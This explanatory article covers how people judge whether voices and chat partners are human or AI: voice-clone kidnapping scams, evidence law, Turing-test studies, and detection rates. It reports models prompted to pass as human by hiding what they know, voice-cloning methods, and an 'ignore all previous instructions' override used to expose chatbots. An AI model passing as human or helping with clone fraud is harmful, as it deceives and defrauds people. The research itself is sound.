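# Lay Judgments of Human or Machine as Evidence in Law and in AI Evaluation

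## What does it mean to use people's judgments of human or machine as evidence?

A lay judgment of human or machine is an opinion, based on ordinary perception rather than a forensic method, about whether a voice, caller or chat partner is a person or a computer program. The term also covers opinions about whether a recording or image is genuine or fake. Judges use these opinions when deciding whether a jury may hear a recording, regulators when deciding whether a company's phone calls broke the law, and universities when deciding whether a student cheated. Researchers who test AI systems collect thousands of them to measure how humanlike a system is.

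*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered from an unknown number in May 2026. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologizing. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she could not find her daughter at the grocery store where the caller had promised to release her, Del Mastro phoned her. Her daughter had been at work the entire time. In July, Del Mastro told senators, "It was absolutely her voice" (IANS, 2026), at *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing on fraud against older Americans.

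The same committee had heard a similar story three years before. In *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Schildhorn (2023) describes a call in February 2020 from a crying man who said he was Schildhorn's son and that police had arrested him after a car accident. Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer with over 40 years of experience, had "no doubt" that the voice, including its cadence, was his son's. He was on his way to the bank to get $9,000 for a bond when his real son called by video.

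### Three questions inside one opinion

"It was absolutely her voice" touches on three questions that people easily confuse: whether a human or a machine produced the sound, whose voice it was, and whether a recording is genuine, meaning it is what the person presenting it says it is.

Whether a voice is human, whose voice it is, and whether a recording is genuine are separate questions, and they can have different answers. An accomplice who imitates the daughter is human but is not the daughter. A voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person, comes from a machine, and its identity is harder to settle because the sound copies the daughter but the words are not hers. If someone splices the daughter's real sentences into an order she never spoke, the speaker is human and is the daughter, but the recording is false. If Del Mastro had taped her call, the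 tape would be a genuine recording of a fraud, whatever produced the sobbing. It would be a fake only if somebody offered it as a recording of her daughter.

Once the children turned up safe, both parents had excellent evidence that the voice on the phone was not their child's. Concluding that a machine produced it takes a further step. Schildhorn took that step because AI was the only explanation he could come up with; his testimony contains no recording and no technical analysis. A human impostor could also explain the call, since the crying and a frightened father's expectations would have made the voice easier to mistake for his child's. A voice clone may still be the better explanation, but the case for it has to come from what cloning software could do in February 2020, and his recognizing the voice adds little.

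Statistics on fraud have the same weakness. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance in which 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake (a recording, image or video fabricated or altered with AI to pass as genuine). Arshad warns that the figure may be too low because victims do not always realize that the scammers used AI. It could also be too high, because a victim who has read about voice cloning may mistake an ordinary impostor for a cloned voice.

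American evidence law lets an opinion about who is speaking stand in for judgments about whether a recording is genuine and whether the speaker is a machine. *AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court* (Wexler, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under Rule 901(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can get a recording admitted by calling someone who knows the speaker's voice and says the recording sounds like it. The court accepts this opinion as enough to show that the recording is genuine, even if nobody has considered whether a machine was speaking. But listeners do not answer these questions equally well. In the paper's experiments, they took a real voice and its clone for the same person about 80% of the time, and told real clips from AI-generated ones with 64% accuracy.

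### What the answer can prove

Someone may offer a lay judgment as evidence of what the speaker was or of the impression the speaker made. Del Mastro's statement is worthless as proof that her daughter was on the line, but it would be valuable in a fraud case against the callers, because her mistake shows that the deception worked and why she sent the money.

If a judgment is used to prove what the speaker was, a court needs to know how often people in the same position judge correctly. If it is used to prove an impression, its accuracy doesn't matter, but the witness's honesty and memory do, as does whose impression it is. Del Mastro was speaking more than two months after the call and already knew the outcome. Her account establishes that the voice convinced her, but it is much weaker evidence that the voice would convince most parents, because parents who hang up on a bad imitation have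 no reason to testify before the Senate. A claim about people in general requires judgments from many listeners, chosen without regard to their answers.

The same judgment can be evidence of what something was or of the impression it made, depending on what is in question. Suppose a man says that a telemarketer "sounded like a robot". If he is suing over automated calls, he offers this to prove that a machine was talking. If the company admits to using a machine but claims that nobody could have mistaken it for a person, his statement supports the company's claim. A teacher who thinks that an essay reads like a chatbot's work is making a claim about who wrote it, and the impression matters only as support for that claim. Someone evaluating an AI system already knows which chat partner was the machine and uses people's judgments to learn how well it passed as human.

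People who make these judgments have very different opportunities to examine what they are judging. Witnesses who testify or give a statement in a legal matter usually describe a call they heard once and had no reason to study. Jurors and judges can replay a recording but cannot ask the voice questions. Study participants often can, and they know that a machine may be present. Consumers and employees decide on the spot and are generally the first to rely on their own judgment. Arshad gives the example of a finance worker in Hong Kong who suspected a phishing attempt in 2024, then joined a video call where everyone else was fake but looked and sounded like colleagues he recognized. He dropped his doubts and paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

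His suspicion was right, but he dropped it after seeing and hearing the evidence against it. Similarly, a lawyer friend who had heard Schildhorn's story but not the voice told him that something was off. In all three frauds, the circumstances were a better guide than the sound. Del Mastro and Schildhorn learned the truth when they reached, or heard from, the real child.

### Turing's imitation game

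The best-known procedure for collecting people's judgments of human or machine is the Turing test. Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he believed to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

In the first version of Turing's game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by questioning them. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though saying she is the woman doesn't help because the man can say the same. Their answers are typed so that tone of voice gives nothing away. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

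Turing did not specify how to score the game, but he forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three ways of setting a pass mark. Some writers adopt the forecast itself, some require the machine to convince interrogators more often than chance, and others compare interrogators' accuracy with their accuracy in the game between the man and the woman. The choice can decide the result. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 as the human in 36% of games when it had no instructions to play a particular kind of person. Interrogators were therefore right 64% of the time, which is low enough for the model to pass by Turing's forecast but not by the comparison with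 chance. Turing probably did not intend the forecast as a pass mark. In a BBC discussion in 1952, he said that success with no questions barred was at least a hundred years away, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

In the broadcast, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing also replaced the lone interrogator with a jury. Each jury had to judge a number of times, sometimes with a real man on the other end, and the machine passed if it fooled a considerable proportion of the jurors. Turing allowed the machine any trick that made it seem more human. Jurors could ask or assert whatever they liked, and their questions did not have to be real questions, "any more than questions in a law court are really questions".

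Researchers now run the game in two forms. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one hidden partner and judges whether it is a human or an AI. Turing knew this form as the viva voce, the oral examination that reveals whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it by rote. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used this form, with five-minute conversations. In a three-party test, Turing's original arrangement, the interrogator faces one human and one AI side by side and has to pick the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used this form, with two simultaneous chats on a split screen.

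The difference between two-party and three-party tests affects what a wrong answer shows. In a two-party test, a trusting interrogator may call every partner human, and the AI then scores well without imitating anyone. Researchers therefore also need to know how often interrogators call real humans human. Trustfulness cannot distort a three-party test in this way, because the interrogator must call one partner human and the other a machine. But the AI's score then depends on the person it plays against, and a dull or evasive human makes it look better. A phone call like Del Mastro's resembles a two-party test, with the large difference that nobody had told her there was anything to detect.

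The interrogators' answers determine whether a machine passes either test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* accordingly separates the empirical question of whether machines can pass from the conceptual question of whether passing would show thought or intelligence. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

As of late 2026, a chatbot with suitable instructions can pass for a person over several minutes of typed conversation. Jones and Bergen showed this with models that are now well over a year old. Cheap commercial services can copy a person's voice from less than a minute of speech. But *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports the first Turing test of systems that hold a spoken conversation, and none of the nine systems passed.

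### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a listener hears 200 phone calls, 40 from AI callers and 160 from people, and judges whether each caller is a human or a machine. The counts below are invented.

| | Listener answers "AI" | Listener answers "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI caller | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Human caller | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The hit rate is the share of AI callers that the listener labels as AI, here 28 of 40, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of human callers that the listener labels as AI, here 32 of 160, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 156 of 200 (28 for AI callers and 128 for human callers), or 78%. The base rate is the share of all calls that come from an AI, here 40 of 200, or 20%, whatever the listener answers.

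Accuracy can mislead when one kind of caller is much more common than the other. If 160 of 200 calls come from people, a listener who answers "human" every time is 80% accurate, which is higher than 78%, but has a hit rate of zero because they never identify a machine. The hit rate and the false alarm rate together give a better picture. When they are equal, the listener is as likely to say "AI" about a person as about a machine, so the answer carries no information. The likelihood ratio, which compares the two rates, is used to judge how much weight one answer deserves.

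Chance is the score expected from blind guessing. Someone who tosses a coin for each judgment will be right about half the time whatever the base rate, and in a three-party test, where the interrogator chooses which of two partners is human, chance is always 50%. Researchers usually report the results of that test as the AI's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the AI as the human. The interrogator is right in the remaining games. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 a persona prompt, which told it to play a particular kind of person, its win rate was 73%, so interrogators were right in only 27% of games, far below chance. They evidently noticed some difference between the two partners but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

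The base rate also affects how likely an answer of "AI" is to be correct. In the table, the listener gives that answer 60 times and is right 28 times, slightly less than half. If 100 of the 200 calls had come from machines, the same listener, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, would have answered "AI" 90 times and been right 70 times, or 78%. Researchers set the base rate when they design an experiment, often at one half, but no one controlled it for the calls to Del Mastro's phone, and a court that hears a witness say "it was a machine" seldom has a figure for it.

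## How often do people recognise an AI in a text conversation?

The listener in that example, whose error rates were invented, caught 70% of the machines and mistook 20% of the people for machines. Most real rates for typed conversation are worse, and they vary widely. In some experiments people identify the AI four times in five, while in others they pick it as the human three times in four. Much of this variation comes from the instructions that researchers gave the model.

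The first large measurements came from two-party tests. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played *Human or Not?*, an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a language model and then said which it was. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a model. They must have done better than 68% with human partners, which suggests that they leaned towards answering "human". In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games when it used the best prompt tested. They called real people human in only 66% of games, which gives a hit rate of about 50% for detecting AI and a false alarm rate of 34%. In the later two-party study by Jones and colleagues, interrogators called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and GPT-4o,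 a newer OpenAI model, 77% of the time.

### Three-party games with a control

A three-party test should be harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it with a real person instead of an idea of one. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) got a very different result in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They posted their first findings as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal version adds longer games.

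The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 paid workers from the research website Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human hidden partner, so the AI competed against people from the same pool as its judges. The interrogator wrote first in both chats. Players could send one message at a time, up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the AI's replies according to their length so that speed would not reveal it. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, interrogators chose which partner they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. Nobody learned whether they had been right. The two groups played 1,023 games, and a typical chat contained eight messages.

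The main models tested were GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The baselines were GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s program that uses simple rules to turn the user's own words into replies. ELIZA also served as a control for careless judging. A 50% win rate could mean that interrogators can't tell an AI from a person or that they are choosing at random, but if they were choosing at random, ELIZA would also win about half the time.

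Jones and Bergen instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They tried five prompts and seven models, then chose this prompt and the two main models because the combination did best. Their headline figures therefore measure how often people recognise a well-disguised model, which a fraudster might also use, and are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots.

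The table gives the win rates in the five-minute games.

| AI system | Persona prompt | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators correctly identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so the control worked. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was unhelpful and abrupt. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

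The same reasoning may explain why GPT-4.5 beat real people. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each partner with their idea of a human and of an AI, and a model can fit their idea of a human better than a randomly chosen person does. The real people were also at a disadvantage because nobody had told them to play a character. Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had posed as a slangy, introverted 19-year-old.

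Students did better than online workers against every system. Against GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without a persona prompt, students identified the human nearly three times in four, while the workers were not reliably better than chance. Students were more likely to ask about logic and math, and workers to ask about emotions or to invite the partner to say something taboo. Their questions cannot fully explain the gap, because students did better than workers with all but one of the strategies. Jones and Bergen think shared knowledge may have helped, since a student can ask another student about lunch spots on campus. If so, a person's ability to recognize an AI depends partly on what they have in common with the human it is imitating. Even so, students judged GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, rather than their fellow student, to be the human in 69% of games.

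### What interrogators asked and noticed

Interrogators made small talk about the partner's day or job in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. In 19% of games they asked directly whether the partner was human, and in 13% they tested whether the partner knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the look of the game's screen. They asked about knowledge and reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%.

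Interrogators rarely used the strategies that worked best, which were saying something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, and trying to override the model's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful, because language models are trained on a vast amount of text about both and can easily discuss them. The advantage of the unusual strategies is less certain than it looks. Few interrogators tried them, and because Jones and Bergen did not assign strategies at random, those who did may have been more skilled to begin with.

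To explain their verdicts, interrogators most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many reported only a gut feeling. The most accurate verdicts rested on how directly a partner handled questions and on what the partner did not know. One interrogator correctly judged a partner to be human because they lacked knowledge that "any AI should" have. To pass, a model therefore has to hide what it knows, and Bergen told UC San Diego that successful models won by making mistakes as a person would.

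A cue that helps people recognise one model's writing can fail with the next model. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed each of 3,824 people two written explanations of the same short story, which was about a lie or a misunderstanding, for example. One explanation was by a person and the other was by GPT-4 or GPT-5, which had not been told to imitate anybody. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, people asked to pick out the AI's answer scored 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5. People asked to pick out the human's answer scored 1.10 and 0.27. People did better when looking for the AI's answer, even though the two tasks are logically the same because each pair contained one answer of each kind.

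GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, and readers rightly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than the human ones and differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but readers still gave weight to length. This explains some of the decline in their accuracy. The newer answers were also harder to tell apart from human ones. A statistical model that used a dozen features of the text identified the source 98% of the time with GPT-4 and 93% with GPT-5.

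### Threads, chat rooms and friends

People who only read a conversation cannot ask questions designed to expose an AI. For *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) recruited 251 people and showed them a Reddit post with two comment threads side by side. The threads had the same length and structure, but Reddit users had written one and a single language model had written all of the other. The researchers kept the answers of 203 participants, who picked the human thread 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when the other thread was by GPT-4o and 56% when it was by Meta's Llama 3 70B.

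The models thus fooled people in 39% of comparisons, close to the win rates of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa when Jones and Bergen gave them no persona. Bouleimen and colleagues also gave the models no persona and only asked them to behave like Reddit users. GPT-4o fooled 34% of their readers but only 21% of interrogators in the live chats. The texts and participants also differed, but this gap would be expected if asking questions helps people recognise an AI. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), judges who saw only finished transcripts judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did actual humans.

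Readers were most accurate on threads with eight comments, and their accuracy fell to about chance with 16, perhaps because they got tired. About half of the 58 most successful readers mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor. Some complained that the AI's comments were too long, although the researchers had told the models to match the human word counts. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the models said less in the same number of words, which could make their comments seem longer.

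People appear to do much better in the Turing Hotel, an online experiment that Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*. Seventeen people, 13 of them with a background in computing, joined anonymous chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. They did not know how many of the others were language models, and they were 72% accurate when asked afterwards to identify the humans. The experiment used small open models, which fitted in poorly even though each had a prompt describing a personality. People wrote about five words per message, and the models wrote more than three times as many. In most rooms the models also sent between 60% and 95% of the messages.

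The 72% accuracy figure is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, which someone guessing would manage one time in eight. By that standard, 72% would be very high. But they also report that people identified 66% of the real humans, and that half of the partners people called human were AIs. If the 72% instead counts partners one by one, as the separate accuracy figures for each model suggest, these numbers imply that only about 28% of the partners were human. A participant who called everyone an AI would then also have scored 72%. On this reading, people correctly identified about 75% of the AIs and mistook 34% of the humans for AIs, so they could tell the difference to some extent, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show this. With 17 participants, neither reading supports a general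 estimate.

Jones and Bergen offered no reward for a correct verdict, so their interrogators may not have tried very hard. Wellyanto and colleagues offered cash prizes. They built an AI system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's private messages, and had twenty of the author's friends and colleagues chat with the author and the imitation together. The interrogators identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65%. With so few rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the result doesn't show whether money or friendship helps. Players also had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, so friends could not use their best method, which is to ask about shared experiences such as what they had given each other for a birthday.

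### Do short games understate what people can do?

Critics of Turing tests have long objected to untrained judges who make quick decisions under artificial constraints. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) applies this objection to *Human or Not?*, which made players alternate messages and limited the length of each one. According to the paper, the AI would have more chances to reveal its weaknesses in a freer conversation. Jones and Bergen's game also made players take turns and kept messages short, and its interrogators had no training. If people could do much better in better conditions, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate reflects the hurried format as much as the model's ability to pass as human.

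In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and asked it which partner was the human. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89%. When the AI had the persona prompt, accuracy fell from 69% to 40% for the interrogators and from 96% to 59% for Claude, while GPTZero's held steady. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in word choice, which people would not necessarily learn to notice even with more time. Its success shows that the transcripts contained traces of the machine, but not that the interrogators could have used them.

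Jones and Bergen tested the objection about time by recruiting 205 more online workers for 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with no option to stop early. A typical chat grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa with the persona 56% and ELIZA 17%. Interrogators still did no better than chance against either language model.

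Only LLaMa allows a fair comparison of the two lengths, because it had the same persona prompt and faced online workers both times. Its win rate was 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones. A nine-point gap between samples of about 140 and 150 games could easily arise by chance. Even if the gap is real, the extra ten minutes raised interrogators' accuracy from 35% to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5's 59% is lower than the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved against online workers, but both the model and the length changed, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

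The longer games weaken the objection about time but not the one about training. Jones and Bergen did not test experts, conversations of an hour or more, or interrogators who practice and learn from feedback. They also did not teach anyone the rare strategies that seemed to work. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones point out that a Turing test also evaluates the judge, and its merit depends on how well the judge can tell humans from machines.

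Games like these may also overstate how well people recognise an AI in ordinary life, because every interrogator knew that one of the two partners was a machine and had no other task than to find it. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave no such warning. They put 786 people into teams of three that worked on a shared task by text chat, without telling them beforehand that some teams included one or two AI agents. Afterwards the participants marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

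Participants called 32% of the AI teammates AI, and 28% of the human ones. Leaving out the "not sure" answers changes the rates to 38% and 33%, which is still a small difference. People tended to suspect teammates who replied fast or sounded scripted, but these impressions had little to do with who was an AI. The chats did contain enough evidence for software to separate the AI agents from the people with high accuracy, as Jones and Bergen's transcripts did.

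At a false alarm rate of 28%, someone judging three humans will wrongly suspect at least one of them about 62% of the time, if the judgments are independent. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of people in online discussions with no AI believed an AI had taken part. In discussions that did include an AI, the share was at most 66%. A participant's belief that an AI was present is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

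## How often do people recognise a synthetic or cloned voice?

Speech should be easier to judge than typed text, because a voice carries accent, breath and intonation as well as words. In the early 2020s, listeners spotted synthetic speech about three-quarters of the time. They do worse with the best current voices, and cloning means they can also be wrong about whose voice they are hearing.

Cloning software has two parts, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). An encoder network turns a recording of someone speaking into a compact description of the voice. A decoder then uses that description to produce new speech in the same voice, working from either text or a recording of somebody else. A few seconds of recorded speech are enough to clone a voice, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026). *People are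 poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician earned $150 for faking President Biden's voice with a service that cost as little as $5 a month. Tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received the resulting robocall in January 2024.

### Two studies with the same 220 voices

Barrington and colleagues used the same service, ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of ordinary people. They started with recordings of 220 Americans reading sentences aloud and answering open-ended questions. They gave the software only two recordings from each speaker, then had the clone speak the words of that speaker's other recordings. They recruited 604 listeners online and split them into two groups.

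The 304 listeners in the identity study heard two voices in a row, saying different things, and judged whether they belonged to the same person. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were AI-generated. To make strangers harder to tell apart, they used software to match each speaker with the most similar other voice. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs from one real speaker, 83% of pairs in which one clip was the speaker's clone, and 11% of pairs from two similar strangers.

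A listener's judgment that two clips are of the same person is therefore good evidence against a similar-sounding stranger but very little evidence against a clone. The clones were still not perfect copies. When both clips were real, 59% of listeners answered "same person" every time, but only 27% did so when one was a clone. Two clones of one voice were matched more consistently than two real clips of one person. When listeners were ranked by how often they answered "same person", the listener at the 25th percentile did so every time for two clones and 86% of the time for two real clips.

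The other 300 listeners took part in the naturalness study. They heard two real and two AI-generated voices as examples, then judged clips one at a time, half of which were AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the AI clips. Accuracy varied widely between listeners, and about a fifth did no better than chance on the AI clips.

Most of the clips were short, about five seconds on average, whereas the Biden robocall lasted 40 seconds. Listeners in the naturalness study did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Listeners in the identity study answered "same person" more often for longer clips and for scripted ones.

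Because the unscripted answers also tended to be longer, Barrington and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by playing 25 new clips to 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. Accuracy had a weak positive correlation with clip length. A statistical model that included both effects did not confirm either, since the longer clips were still more often unscripted. The researchers suggest that people who suspect a fake should keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. This advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because listeners could not ask questions and the "unscripted" clones were reading transcripts of answers that a real person had improvised.

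Listeners said they relied mostly on inflection, breathing and background noise. Everyone correctly classified the same six recordings. All six were real, and five were unscripted, with audible noise, mouth clicks and "ums". But background noise was a poor guide overall, and the researchers recommend ignoring it because real phone calls can have any kind of noise.

### Clones and invented voices

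People judge some AI-generated faces to be human more often than they do photographs of real people, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They took recordings of 40 people from a public database, each reading one sentence. They then used ElevenLabs to make 40 generic voices, invented to match a requested gender, age and accent, and 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of one real speaker's speech.

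Fifty British residents judged the human voices mixed with the generic AI ones, another fifty judged them mixed with the clones, and a third fifty heard all 120. They rated how real each voice sounded and then decided whether it was human or AI-generated. Listeners identified the generic voices fairly easily in the first experiment, calling 41% of them human, against 81% of the real voices. In the second, they called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, and their sensitivity was 0.10, barely better than guessing. Results were similar in the third experiment, where listeners called 39% of the generic voices, 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human.

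On average, then, the clones did not sound more human than the real voices. This hyperrealism did appear for some speakers, whose clones received higher realness ratings than their own recordings, but other clones sounded much less real than the person they copied.

Barrington and colleagues' listeners could tell clones from people to some extent, while Lavan and colleagues' listeners hardly could, although both teams used the same company's cloning tool. Part of the difference is probably due to how the teams prepared their clips. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip and avoided recordings with hesitations. These sounds made six of Barrington and colleagues' real recordings unmistakably human. Lavan and colleagues' result is therefore closer to what a careful forger could achieve with one well-chosen sentence, but their editing also made the real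 speakers harder to recognise as human, because it removed their breaths too.

Listeners judged the same 40 recordings of human voices to be human 81% of the time in the first experiment but 62% in the second, only because the AI voices around them had improved. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of human voices judged to be AI, doubled from 19% to 38%. Lavan and colleagues suspect that people second-guess themselves when the fakes are good. The false alarm rate thus depends partly on what else the listener has been hearing, which makes it hard to apply a rate from an experiment to a single phone call.

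Lavan and colleagues' British participants were more likely to call a voice human if it had a British accent than an American one. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments with cloned voices in which differences in accent biased listeners' decisions about whether two recordings came from the same person. Someone who says a caller sounded artificial may be responding partly to a foreign accent.

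### What has changed since 2021

Listeners seemed to do better in older studies. In an online game that ran in 2021, 472 people judged real speech and the output of 13 synthesis systems with 73% accuracy. Mai and colleagues found the same figure in 2023 with 529 English and Mandarin speakers. Hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped them only slightly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, reported 81% for audio clips of speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, whose voices most Americans know. In a later video experiment, their participants caught 83% of the fakes voiced by an actor but only 72% of those voiced by text-to-speech software.

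People's accuracy at recognising synthetic voices varies widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve of them. Accuracy was between 60% and 80% in many, but only 42% in one study of university students. The choice of synthesis system alone could change average accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The lowest figure, 16%, was for clips that mixed genuine and synthetic speech. Listeners in that test chose from three answers, so guessing would have produced about 33%.

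*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated the 2021 game with the same interface and much newer voices. In 35,532 judgments by 1,768 players about 138 systems, accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Accuracy on fakes varied widely by system. Players caught about 75% of the fakes from an older family of synthesizers but only 61% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to buy. The 61% figure is almost exactly what Barrington and colleagues had measured with ElevenLabs.

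Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech. They may be right, but Lavan and colleagues' experiments suggest a simpler explanation. The 2026 players heard real clips mixed with better fakes, which alone can make people doubt genuine recordings within a single session. The real clips also differed, since two of the three collections that supplied them date from after 2021. Players in 2026 mistook real speech for fake more than a third of the time.

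The table converts these results into hit rates and false alarm rates. In every study, listeners knew that some of the voices were AI-generated.

| Study | AI voices | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening game, 2021 | 13 older systems | 73% | 27% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 138 systems | 71% | 36% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment | Generic voices | 59% | 19% |
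| Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | Clones | 42% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, third experiment | Generic voices | 61% | 28% |
| Lavan and colleagues, third experiment | Clones | 30% | 28% |

### Voices that the listener knows

Del Mastro and Schildhorn were listening to a voice they had known for decades, while almost all the listeners in the table were judging strangers. Familiarity should help, since people can recognise friends, relatives and celebrities by voice. According to *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, they do this better with longer recordings and worse when filtering alters the sound.

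Matching unfamiliar voices is harder than Barrington and colleagues' 100% result suggests. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who compared pairs of recordings of 100 American public figures. When the two clips came from different parts of one recording, listeners answered "same person" 91% of the time. They gave that answer 69% of the time when the clips came from different interviews or podcasts with the same real person, 59% when one clip was real and the other was a clone, and 26% when the clips were of two different people of similar accent, age and gender. Barrington and colleagues' speakers had probably made all their recordings in one sitting, which would explain why their listeners found real pairs so easy.

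Clones of Tang and Groh's speakers therefore scored only ten points lower than genuine second recordings. The speakers were famous, but listeners picked the right name from a short list in just 22% of trials, so most of these judgments came from people who did not know the voice.

There is little evidence on people who know the original voice, and it is mixed. Gohsen and colleagues describe a study in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice and played it to people familiar with the professor. They recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time, though 50% is not the right baseline for guessing because they could choose among five answers, including "no idea". *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* cloned the voices of pairs of adults who knew each other, and 47 of them rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friend. They rated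 the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or about equal, whereas strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Friends evidently hear something that strangers miss, but a slightly lower trust rating does not show that they would hang up on a cloned voice.

### Telephone lines, pressure and conversation

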